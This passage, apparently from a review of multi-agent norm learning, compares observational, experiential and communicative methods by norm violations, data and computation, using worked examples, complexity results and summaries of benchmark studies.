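No experiment appears to have put all three families of methods into the same society and measured how many norms the agents break and how much data and computation they use. A few studies measure one of these quantities for one method. For the rest, calculations with invented numbers can at least show what each quantity depends on.

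### Broken norms

Trial and error is the only method that requires the learner to break a norm to discover it. Suppose a group punishes half of all breaches. An agent that repeats a forbidden action until it is punished will break the norm twice on average, so with ten such norms it will commit about 20 breaches. In an open system, the group suffers these breaches again with each arrival, so a hundred newcomers would commit about 2,000.

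How much a violation harms others depends on the norm. If a newcomer drops litter, everyone in the park has to walk past it, whether or not anybody objects. In the discussion experiment by Wynn and colleagues, a newcomer that breaks the norm mainly harms itself, because it gets no help while the established agents continue to help one another.

Li and colleagues do account for harm to others in NormGym by recording the other agents' average reward and how many steps those agents need to reach their goals. But the benchmark's main score counts violations only in the test episodes, after the newcomer has stopped learning, so an agent that broke the norm fifty times while learning it could get the same score as one that broke it twice.

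An agent that learns norms by watching breaks none while it learns, but once it acts, it can break more than an agent that learns by trial and error. The Bayesian learner that Cranefield and colleagues tested on seven norms reached a behavioural precision of about 65%. If it then chose at random among the plans it considered acceptable, it would break a norm on about 35 of its first 100 journeys. An agent that learned seven prohibitions by trial and error, breaking each one twice, would commit 14 breaches. The comparison favours trial and error because it assumes that the experimenting agent already knows which seven actions to test, and that the watcher doesn't learn from its own sanctions once it acts, although a sensible watcher would.

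Agents that learn by watching also adopt rules that nobody enforces. Wynn and colleagues found that the better a newcomer followed the real norm, the more it copied the group's meaningless habits. Copying these habits breaks no norms, but it wastes effort. Newcomers copied them less if their design directed them to the messages the group had refused.

An agent that asks others about norms may break one because it believed a false answer. If informants are right 80% of the time, one in five will tell the agent that a forbidden action is allowed. Being told that an allowed action is forbidden only makes the agent too cautious.

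### How long it takes to get evidence

Suppose other agents break a norm on 1% of the occasions when it applies, and the group again punishes half of all breaches. An agent that only watches then sees a sanction once every 200 occasions on average, and needs to watch about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. An agent that deliberately breaks the norm is punished after two attempts on average, and has a 97% chance of being punished within five.

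This advantage depends on knowing what to test. If the agent has 40 unfamiliar actions and tries each of them five times, it also needs 200 acts. Other assumptions change the comparison:

| Acts in which others break the norm | Breaches that bring a sanction | Watcher's average wait | Average wait when testing the right action | Tries needed to check 40 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 200 acts | 2 acts | 200 |
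| 10% | 50% | 20 acts | 2 acts | 200 |
| 1% | 10% | 1,000 acts | 10 acts | 1,320 |
| None | 50% | Forever | 2 acts | 200 |

The last column allows enough tries to leave a 3% chance of missing any given prohibition. That takes five tries per action at a 50% sanction rate and 33 at a 10% rate. Weak enforcement slows both agents that observe and agents that experiment. Other agents' compliance with norms slows only the observers, and a larger set of possible actions slows only the experimenters.

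These figures help to reconcile the two views of trial and error mentioned earlier. The two-act wait supports Alcaraz and colleagues, who call interaction "sample-efficient for norms that generate feedback", while the 200 tries support Savarimuthu's objection. An agent can efficiently check a suspected norm by trial and error, but searching for one this way is inefficient. Savarimuthu calls the search "computationally expensive", but in his example the agent has many actions to try and does very little calculation after each one.

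The watcher's figure of 200 acts is too low if the watcher cannot tell which of several acts led to the sanction, because it will then need to see more than one sanction. An agent that changes one thing at a time has less difficulty with this. The figure is too high if the watcher also learns from people's choices, because the 199 unsanctioned acts are then evidence too.

Two methods that require the same number of acts can also take different amounts of time. If 20 customers eat at once, an agent that watches can observe 200 meals in ten sittings, whereas an agent that experiments has to eat every meal itself. A watching agent gains even more if it learns of sanctions it did not see, as the agents did when Vinitsky and colleagues gave them access to every sanction in the group.

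While it watches, however, the newcomer may get nothing else done. Wynn and colleagues include this trade-off in their experiment by setting *ε*, the probability that the newcomer sits out a round to observe. They leave it to future work to design a newcomer that decides for itself when to watch and when to take part.

### How many agents to ask

For communication, the relevant quantity is the number of answers. Suppose each informant is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the newcomer believes the majority:

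| Informants | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 94% |

With three informants, for example, the chance that all are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The chance that at least two are right is therefore about 90%.

A few answers are therefore enough for one specific question. But a newcomer that asks five informants about 40 actions needs 200 answers, the same as the number of acts in the earlier examples, and should expect about two of the 40 majority answers to be wrong. It could instead ask "What is forbidden here?", which takes far fewer questions but reveals only the norms that informants think to mention.

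Asking more informants lowers accuracy if most of them are mistaken. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time.

### Norms that watching cannot reveal

In some societies, a newcomer could watch forever without identifying the norm. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, describe a market in which several customers want the same product and the producer can serve only one at a time. The newcomer knows the producer follows one of two norms, serving customers either in a fixed rotation or in the order of their requests. It can see who is waiting but not the producer's list.

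If everyone places a request at the start and places another as soon as the producer has served them, both norms lead to the same order of service, so more observation will not distinguish them.

Huang and colleagues then let the newcomer cancel its request and place it again. In a queue, the newcomer loses its place when it does this, so other customers may come between it and the customer who was just ahead, whereas in a rotation it keeps its turn. By cancelling at least twice, the newcomer can tell the two norms apart.

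An agent breaks no norm by running this experiment. Trial and error is dangerous when an agent can learn only by taking a forbidden action, but sometimes a harmless action gives the same information.

### What researchers have measured

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* gives the most direct measurement of how much data agents need to learn norms. Oldenburg and Tan's Bayesian watcher learned most of a group's five norms within 300 steps. They contrast this with earlier work in which agents needed millions of steps to learn from sanctions through "model-free" reinforcement learning, where an agent adjusts its behaviour without predicting what will happen next.

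The gap is real, but it doesn't show that watching needs thousands of times less data than trying, because the Bayesian watcher started with more knowledge. It had a list of 68 candidate norms that included the real ones, and it knew how the environment worked and what the other agents wanted. The model-free agents had to learn how to move and find food as well as which norms to follow.

More data also lowered the share of the watcher's accepted norms that were real, from 47% at step 75 to 32% at step 300.

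NormGym shows a similar gap between language models and conventional deep reinforcement learning agents, both of which act and receive sanctions. Li and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent from scratch for each norm and gave it a million steps, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. The language models had already learned a great deal about spaces, goals and rules. Prior knowledge may therefore affect how much data a learner needs as much as whether it observes others or acts itself.

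An agent with enough prior knowledge could identify a norm very quickly by trial and error. Suppose exactly one of Oldenburg and Tan's 68 candidates were in force, the group punished every breach, and the agent could always find an action that half of the remaining candidates forbade. Each action would then eliminate half of the remaining candidates, so seven would be enough to identify the norm.

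The closest measurement for communication comes from the NormGym condition in which the experimenters told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm. One accurate statement helped it more than 200 steps of acting and watching did. No comparable figure exists for a newcomer that has to find informants and decide whether to believe them.

### Counting the possible norms

A learner that produces explicit norms has to search through the possible ones. A simplified restaurant example with six actions has only 12 possible simple norms, because each action could be obligatory or forbidden. If a norm also has one action as its condition and another as its deadline, the number rises to 2 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 432, or to 16 million with 200 actions.

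A computer can check 16 million norms one at a time. Checking sets of norms is harder, because a group may hold several norms at once and each additional candidate doubles the number of possible sets. Twelve candidates form 4,096 sets, and 432 form about 10¹³⁰.

Oldenburg and Tan's 68 candidate norms form about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets. At a billion sets a second, a computer would need more than 9,000 years to check them all after each observation. Their learner therefore keeps a separate belief about each norm. This requires only 68 updates per observation, but it is one cause of the false norms described earlier.

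### Why even one norm can be hard to find

*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) showed that finding even a single norm can be hard. Its norms consist of a condition, a required or forbidden state, and a deadline. For example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a highway must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022, *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*).

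The learner receives records of behaviour, each labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and has to find a norm that every unacceptable record violates and no acceptable record violates. The time needed to check a proposed norm grows only in proportion to the length of the records. But each of the norm's three parts can cover any combination of the states in the records, so with *n* different states there are 8^*n* possible prohibitions. That is about a billion for ten states and about 10¹⁸ for 20, which would take a computer 36 years to check at a billion a second.

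Cleverer methods can avoid checking every possibility, but Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. This makes it as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

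The proof translates a well-known NP-complete puzzle, 3SAT, into the search for a norm. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "*A* or *B* or not *C*", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause has at least one true part. For prohibitions, the translation works like this:

1. The records contain two special states, *s* and *t*, and are built so that *s* has to be the norm's condition and *t* its forbidden state. A record therefore violates the norm if *t* follows *s* with no deadline in between.
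2. Each variable becomes a pair of states, one meaning "true" and the other "false". One acceptable record has both states between *s* and *t*, so at least one of them must be a deadline. An unacceptable record has them in two separate stretches from *s* to *t*, so at least one of them must not be. Exactly one state in each pair is therefore a deadline.
3. Each clause becomes an acceptable record with the clause's three parts between *s* and *t*. At least one of the three must be a deadline, just as at least one part of the clause must be true.

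The norm's deadlines therefore give a solution to the puzzle. A program that could always find such norms quickly could also solve 3SAT quickly. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove the same result for obligations, for sets of norms up to a given size, and for finding the smallest change that would correct an existing norm.

### What the result means in practice

NP-completeness describes how the computation needed for the hardest cases grows with the size of the problem. Learning the norms of a small restaurant may still be easy, and a learner may know enough about the setting to rule out most candidate norms at once. NP-completeness also doesn't determine how many observations a learner needs.

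A learner from any family, not only observation, faces the same search if it tries to turn labels into an explicit norm. The labels could come from sanctions on others, sanctions on the learner itself, or an informant who judges examples. A simple reinforcement learner avoids the search because it never states a norm. An agent that hears the norm from an informant also avoids it, since it only has to check the statement against what it has seen.

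Requiring a norm to classify every record correctly is also unrealistic. If half of all breaches go unpunished, a waiter may shout at only one of two customers who leave without tipping. The two customers' records are identical apart from the label, so no norm can classify both correctly.

Even with perfect labels, the language may be too simple to express the norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues show that no norm of this form can separate two example records that differ only because one repeats its first state. A park rule that allows one dropped wrapper but punishes the second could produce such records.

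For these reasons, a practical learner looks for a norm that is good enough. The method in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* starts from an existing norm, makes its condition, forbidden state or deadline broader or narrower, and keeps the version that classifies the most records correctly. Since *n* facts can form up to 2^*n* combinations, the method limits how many it considers, which keeps its running time polynomial. For example, comparing 1,000 candidates on 1,500 journeys of ten states each takes about 15 million checks. But the method may miss a better norm or find no improvement on the original.

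The researchers tested the method in 100 traffic simulations, each with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly generated norm. According to their shorter account, *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Abstract)* (2023), mean accuracy rose from 54% to 78% when the program could change the norm in any direction, although half of the norms improved by ten percentage points or less. Across all the experiments, accuracy improved by about 30% on the journeys the program had used and by about 13% on new ones.

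These results show that an approximate search can be useful despite NP-completeness. They don't measure how well a newcomer would identify a society's norms, because the labels reflected the designers' goals of low emissions and short journeys, and the program already had a norm to start from.

Planning which experiments to perform can be even harder. Huang and colleagues consider a newcomer that knows which systems of norms are possible but not which one is in force. A computer can determine in polynomial time whether the newcomer will eventually find out no matter what it does. Determining whether any course of action would reveal the answer is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder. In both results, the size of the problem is its number of states, which grows very quickly as a designer adds detail.

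### Running time and building effort

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* assumes that a newcomer must identify norms with little or no help from its designer. But the method needs a library of the plans that agents might follow, and a designer would normally have to write it. Each new kind of task adds to this work, so the method may take a long time to set up even if the algorithm runs quickly.

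Trial and error is simple to implement if the environment already supplies sanctions as numbers. In NormGym, the simulator checks every move against the hidden norm and subtracts a penalty from the newcomer's reward. A real restaurant has no such simulator, so the agent would need a component that recognises sanctions, such as a waiter's anger. The learning formula in experiential methods is therefore simple, but the whole agent may not be. Observatory methods that rely on sanctions need the same component.

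Running time also varies widely within each family. A basic reinforcement learner updates one number after each action, while a deep one may need a million steps of training. Among agents that learn by watching, an imitator only has to count what its neighbours do. Oldenburg and Tan's learner must work out how others would behave under each of 68 norms at each of 300 steps, or 20,400 evaluations in all, and they acknowledge that it learns quickly in exchange for "greater runtime complexity".

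In communicative methods, language models may reduce the work of designing a protocol, but they increase computation because an agent has to run a large model to understand each message. Whether they are worth using depends on how many messages the agents send and how often designers would otherwise have to revise the protocol.

There appear to be no published figures for how much work it takes to build a system in any of the three families. Alcaraz and colleagues call for shared benchmarks and suggest measuring accuracy, adaptability, "compliance efficiency" and how well agents can explain their behaviour. Their list does not separately include norm violations during learning, running time or the designer's work, so a benchmark based on it might not measure the main trade-offs.

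On present evidence, the three families compare as follows:

| | Observatory | Experiential | Communicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Norms broken while learning** | None | Usually at least one breach for each prohibition discovered; others may suffer too | None |
| **Norms broken afterwards** | Those the agent missed or misread | Those it never triggered, or broke without a sanction | Those that informants left out or got wrong |
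| **Data** | Long waits if breaches are rare; less if choices are informative | Few acts to test one suspicion; many to search a long list of actions | A few independent answers per question |
| **Computation** | Low for imitation; high for comparing many norms or plans | Low for simple learners; high for deep learning | Low with a fixed protocol; higher with a language model |
| **Building effort** | A way to recognise sanctions, or a model of plans and goals | A reliable reward or sanction signal | A protocol or a language model, and a way to judge informants |
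| **What it assumes** | Others reveal the norm through their behaviour or reactions | Breaches have consequences that the agent can notice | Informants know the norm and report it honestly |
| **Where it fails** | Different norms produce the same visible behaviour | Breaches are too harmful to risk, or nobody reacts to them | Informants share a mistake, lie or forget a norm |

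## What is gained by combining the families?

In the park simulation, an agent that looked only at sanctions suspected that eating was banned as well as littering. Seeing more sanctions would not have ruled out a ban on eating. Asking a regular visitor one question might have ruled it out, but the agent would not have known what to ask about without watching first.

Alcaraz and colleagues recommend, roughly, that an agent observe the society to collect candidate norms, then interact with it to check the uncertain ones. Savarimuthu reaches a similar conclusion from what each source of information lacks. An observer that cannot tell which action provoked a sanction has to ask someone or try the action itself. Informants may lie, so an agent that asks has to compare their answers with what it sees or experiences. An agent that experiments needs a short list of things to try.

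Suppose an agent has watched a park's visitors and thinks it equally likely that the park bans eating or littering. An informant who is right 80% of the time says littering is banned, which raises the odds in favor of littering to 4 to 1. The agent then eats five times in front of visitors who punish half of all breaches, and nobody reacts. If eating were banned, the chance of this would be 1 in 32, so the odds rise to 128 to 1. The chance that the agent is wrong about the ban has fallen from 50% to 20%, and then to less than 1%.

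If the agent's best guess is right, it can test that guess by eating without breaking a norm, but testing it by dropping litter would break one. A newcomer should therefore test only the bans it doubts.

The same approach could help with the meaningless habits that newcomers copy. In an example from Wynn and colleagues, a group expects a smiley face in every message, while one member happens to write in lower case and another likes exclamation marks. A newcomer could copy all three habits, then drop one at a time. If the group enforces only one of them and always refuses to answer a message that lacks it, the newcomer will find the norm after at most one refusal.

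### Three sources in one experiment

Savarimuthu tested a combination of all three families in the driving simulation mentioned earlier. In each round, 100 agents chose the left or the right side of the road and met a randomly chosen partner. They learned in one of three ways:

- from their own meetings only
- from their own meetings and from watching what one other agent did and how it turned out
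- from both of these and from asking one other agent what it had done and what reward it got

The agents used the same formula for everything they learned, with a learning rate of 0.3. The population that used all three sources converged fastest on average over ten runs.

Savarimuthu calls this result intuitive because the agent has more information. But each added source supplied an extra sample per round, so agents with all three had up to three times as much data. The experiment doesn't show that they made better use of each sample. A fairer comparison would give three meetings per round to the agents that learned only by doing.

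The newcomer from the earlier driving example, which values the left at 1 and the right at 0 when it arrives among drivers who keep right, shows the difference. The formula gives:

| What the newcomer learns from | Samples before it switches | Bad meetings before it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Own meetings | 2 | 2 |
| Own meetings and watching | 4 | 2 |
| Own meetings, watching and asking | 3 | 1 |

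When the newcomer combines watching, asking and trial and error, it needs more samples than with trial and error alone, but it has one fewer bad meeting. Watching and asking endanger nobody, so the extra samples can be worthwhile even if the agent learns no more from each.

The experiment also gave the three families little chance to make up for one another's weaknesses. Every source supplied an action and its reward, with nothing missing or ambiguous, and there were only two possible actions. Savarimuthu acknowledges these limits and notes that the experiment covered three of the seven possible combinations of sources.

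### Asking about one candidate at a time

In the restaurant simulation, agents checked the results of their data mining by asking other agents. At regular intervals, each agent took the candidate norm with the strongest support and asked a nearby agent whether it was a norm, for instance whether customers had to tip after paying. If the neighbour said yes, the agent accepted the norm. Otherwise, it moved that candidate to the bottom of its list and asked about the next one. It kept asking after finding a norm, since the restaurant might have others.

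Asking about candidate norms takes less work than asking for all the restaurant's norms. A full list could be long, and most of it might be irrelevant to what the newcomer is doing. The informant would have to recall and send every norm, and the newcomer would have to store and interpret them. A question about one candidate needs only a yes or a no, though the number of questions depends on how well the mining has narrowed the list.

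Asking about a specific candidate also limits what a liar can do. An informant who hears "What are the norms here?" can invent anything, such as a duty to buy the regulars a drink. A newcomer that accepts only norms it already suspects will ignore such an invented norm. But the informant can still deny a real norm or confirm a false one, for example by falsely confirming the ban on eating in the park, which the newcomer already has reason to suspect. The researchers suggest asking several neighbours or deliberately breaking the suspected norm to see what happens, but they tested neither as a defence against lying.

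Even an honest "no" may mean only that the neighbour has not discovered the norm yet, so it makes sense for the agent to keep rejected candidates at the bottom of the list, where it can ask about them again later. A "yes" also does not reveal exceptions to the norm.

Earlier results give a rough idea of what such questions could save. When a group held five norms, Oldenburg and Tan's Bayesian watcher accepted about 13 of its 68 candidates, and about four of those 13 were real. Asking a reliable member about each accepted norm would have taken about 13 questions and removed the nine or so false ones. Asking about all 68 candidates would have taken about five times as many questions, but would also have found the norm that the watcher missed.

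### A few observations to guide self-play

An agent can also learn by trial and error in a simulation, guided by observations of the real group. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) presents such a method for conventions. In self-play, simulated agents learn by playing with one another. They may learn to avoid collisions by all driving on the left, but one of them could then crash on entering a society that drives on the right.

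Before training, the agent therefore receives a small set *D* of observations from the real group. Each consists of a situation *s* and the action *a* that a member took in it. Training then maximises a combination of two quantities:

expected reward + λ Σ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

Here *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the learner would take the observed action in the same situation, the sum covers all the observations in *D*, and λ sets the weight of this sum. The researchers used λ = 1. For 20 observed actions, the sum is about −2 if the learner gives each a probability of 0.9, and about −46 if it gives each a probability of 0.1. Training therefore favours driving on the same side as the group.

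A few observations are enough because the method assumes that the group has already settled on a convention that no member would gain by deviating from. The learner only has to find out which of the possible conventions the group uses, and self-play teaches it the rest. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), a later paper on the same problem, explains that observations help by enlarging the "basin of attraction" of the group's convention, meaning the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved this for a simplified version of the method, in games where the reward for following a convention increases the more consistently one's partner follows it.

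They tested the full method in three games:

- **Traffic.** Ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. In 20 separate training runs, some populations came to drive on the left and others on the right. With 20 observations, two for each agent, a newcomer learned the convention of the group it was about to join.
- **Language.** A speaker used any of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. This allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages. A listener trained with a relatively small number of observations understood its new partner well.
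- **Hunting.** Two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. An agent that went for the stag alone got nothing. Without observations, self-play never led to joint hunting. With a moderate number of observations of agents that hunted, it often did.

The researchers also trained agents by imitation alone on the same observations. These agents did badly in the traffic and hunting games and as listeners. This comparison is more informative than Savarimuthu's because it holds the number of observations constant, so it shows that agents learn more from each observation when they also train by self-play.

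The combined method needs fewer observations but more computation. The traffic agents trained for 800,000 simulated episodes, and the designer had to supply a simulator with realistic rewards. Collisions during training hurt nobody, but if the simulator misrepresents what the group cares about, the agent will learn the wrong behaviour.

The method also suits conventions better than norms that require a sacrifice. If littering saves effort and the simulated visitors do not punish it, using the bin is not in an agent's interest, and the reward will push the learner towards littering regardless of what it has observed. To prevent this, the designer would have to build sanctions into the simulator. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave such conflicts of interest to future work.

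### Public sanctions within reinforcement learning

Vinitsky and colleagues combined watching and trying inside a single agent. As described earlier, one neural network learns from public sanctions to predict what the group will punish. A second network learns by trial and error how to act, and receives the first network's prediction as one of its inputs. With Ψ as the predicted score for the behaviour in view, the agent's internal reward is:

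| The agent's action | Internal reward |
|---|---|
| Punishes when Ψ is at least 0.5 | +α |
| Punishes when Ψ is below 0.5 | −β |
| Does not punish | 0 |

In most experiments β was twice α, so an agent lost more by punishing against the group's pattern than it gained by punishing in line with it.

A norm that the group enforces only occasionally can still pass the threshold of 0.5, because training gives punished and unpunished cases equal total weight. Suppose visitors punish 10 of 100 acts of littering and, by mistake, 9 of 900 innocent acts. Littering accounts for 53% of the punished acts but only 9% of the unpunished ones. With equal weights, its score is 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.09), or about 0.85, even though nine out of ten acts of littering go unpunished.

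The team ran the berry-planting game 20 times and the pollution game ten times. Groups with this design earned more. The number of punishments stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the gain must have come from which behaviour the agents punished rather than from punishing less.

This design has an important gap for newcomers. The agent uses its predictions to decide whom to punish, but it learns to comply mostly by being punished itself. In these games, a second hit soon after the first removes the agent for 25 steps and deducts 10 points. A newcomer could avoid some of this punishment by applying its predictions to its own planned actions.

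Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a shared database of sanctions, such as drivers' honks, could help cars adapt to the customs of different cities. A car could train its network on the database before it arrives in a city, learning from the mistakes of thousands of other drivers. This would depend on the database recording what each driver was doing and why the others honked.

### Combining advice with experience

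*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) combined communication with trial and error in ten video games whose rules the player had to discover. Discovering these rules is similar to discovering social norms, although the rules only describe how a game works. A player who touches the wrong object loses a life, much as an agent that breaks a norm is sanctioned, and an earlier player's advice can prevent the mistake.

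Their learner considers many possible sets of rules, each written as a small program. It updates its belief in a set of rules *T* from its experience *E* and the advice *L*:

*P*(*T* | *E*, *L*) ∝ *P*(*E* | *T*) × *P*(*L* | *T*) × *P*(*T*)

The first factor is the probability of the learner's experience under those rules. The second is the probability, estimated by a language model, that a player who believed those rules would have written that advice. For example, "Avoid yellow at all cost" is more likely to come from a player who believes that yellow objects kill. The third is how plausible the rules were at the start.

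The researchers compared this learner with 120 people. Advice from earlier human players reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the learner. In four of the games, people and learners who were warned about dangers died 37% to 67% less often. A language model acting without the explicit rules solved the first level in only three of the ten games and did not learn significantly better with advice.

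About one message in nine contained an error, and experience did not always correct it. One message wrongly described green blocks as dangerous. The person and the learner that received it avoided green blocks completely for the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times on average. Likewise, a newcomer told of a nonexistent ban may never discover the mistake unless it occasionally tests the advice.

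The learner also does not allow for advisers who have something to gain, such as a waiter who tells every customer to tip.

Combining the two sources could also help a group that receives many newcomers. In another experiment, each learner had only two lives and then wrote advice for the next, through ten generations. Performance improved in the eight games that the first learner had not mastered, although it sometimes fell in two of them. In one of these two, there were two good strategies, but a message could describe only one. A society could ask each newcomer to pass on what it has learned, so that later arrivals don't repeat the same violations. Newcomers should hear from more than one predecessor, however.

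### Language models that watch, ask and act

No published experiment appears to let a language-model newcomer use all three sources to discover an unfamiliar norm. In the NormGym benchmark by Li and colleagues, the newcomer watches and acts but cannot ask. In the discussion experiment by Wynn and colleagues, it watches and sends messages, but the others never tell it the norm.

In the NormGym episode described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol held a false belief from step 40 until it received a sanction itself at step 96. Asking one honest member about the belief at step 40 might have saved those 56 steps, but the agent would have had to notice that its belief needed checking. A designer could remove the need for that judgement by having the agent ask about its current belief at fixed intervals, as the restaurant agents did.

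The same benchmark provides some evidence that combining two kinds of training helps. The small model that reached 13.7% joint success on new norms was trained both to choose permissible actions and to judge other agents' actions. Training on actions alone gave 2.0%, and training on judgements alone gave 0%. The difference is large, but with only three test episodes for each of 17 norms, these rates correspond to seven, one and zero successes out of 51.

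### When one family is enough

Combining families gives the agent more work, because it may need to recognise sanctions, exchange messages and plan safe tests. This work is unnecessary if one source already provides what the agent needs. In the language game, for example, the speaker only had to learn which symbol stood for each of three landmarks. Imitation was enough, so self-play added nothing. The listener also had to learn how to reach the landmark, so it needed both imitation and self-play.

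A second source may also fail to supply what the first one lacks. Advice helped players least in games that depended on quick reactions, because knowing what to do did not give them the skill to do it. In Oldenburg and Tan's apple game, nobody punishes violations, so a newcomer that deliberately broke a suspected norm would learn nothing from the lack of a reaction. Asking would be the better second step, but an informant that saw only the same incident as the newcomer would add little independent evidence.

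Where another source could help, its value depends on how uncertain the agent is and what a mistake would cost. Suppose a customer would gain 1 point from taking a photograph and lose 5 points if the restaurant bans it and the waiter complains. Assume that the waiter always complains about a breach and that an informant always answers correctly:

| Customer's estimate of the chance of a ban | Best expected result without asking | Expected result with asking | Value of the answer |
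|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A customer who thinks there is a 1% chance that photography is forbidden may as well take the photograph, and at 90% they may as well not. Asking is most useful between these extremes, so an agent that has already learned a lot by watching can save its questions for the norms it is unsure about.

The expected number of visits also matters. If there is a 90% chance that photographs are banned, a customer who visits once should not test the rule by taking one. A regular who expects to visit 100 times and would like a photograph each time would gain 6.4 points on average from a single test, because the small chance of 100 permitted photographs outweighs the likely sanction. This calculation counts only the customer's own gains and losses, so if the photograph would upset other diners, the regular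 should ask first.
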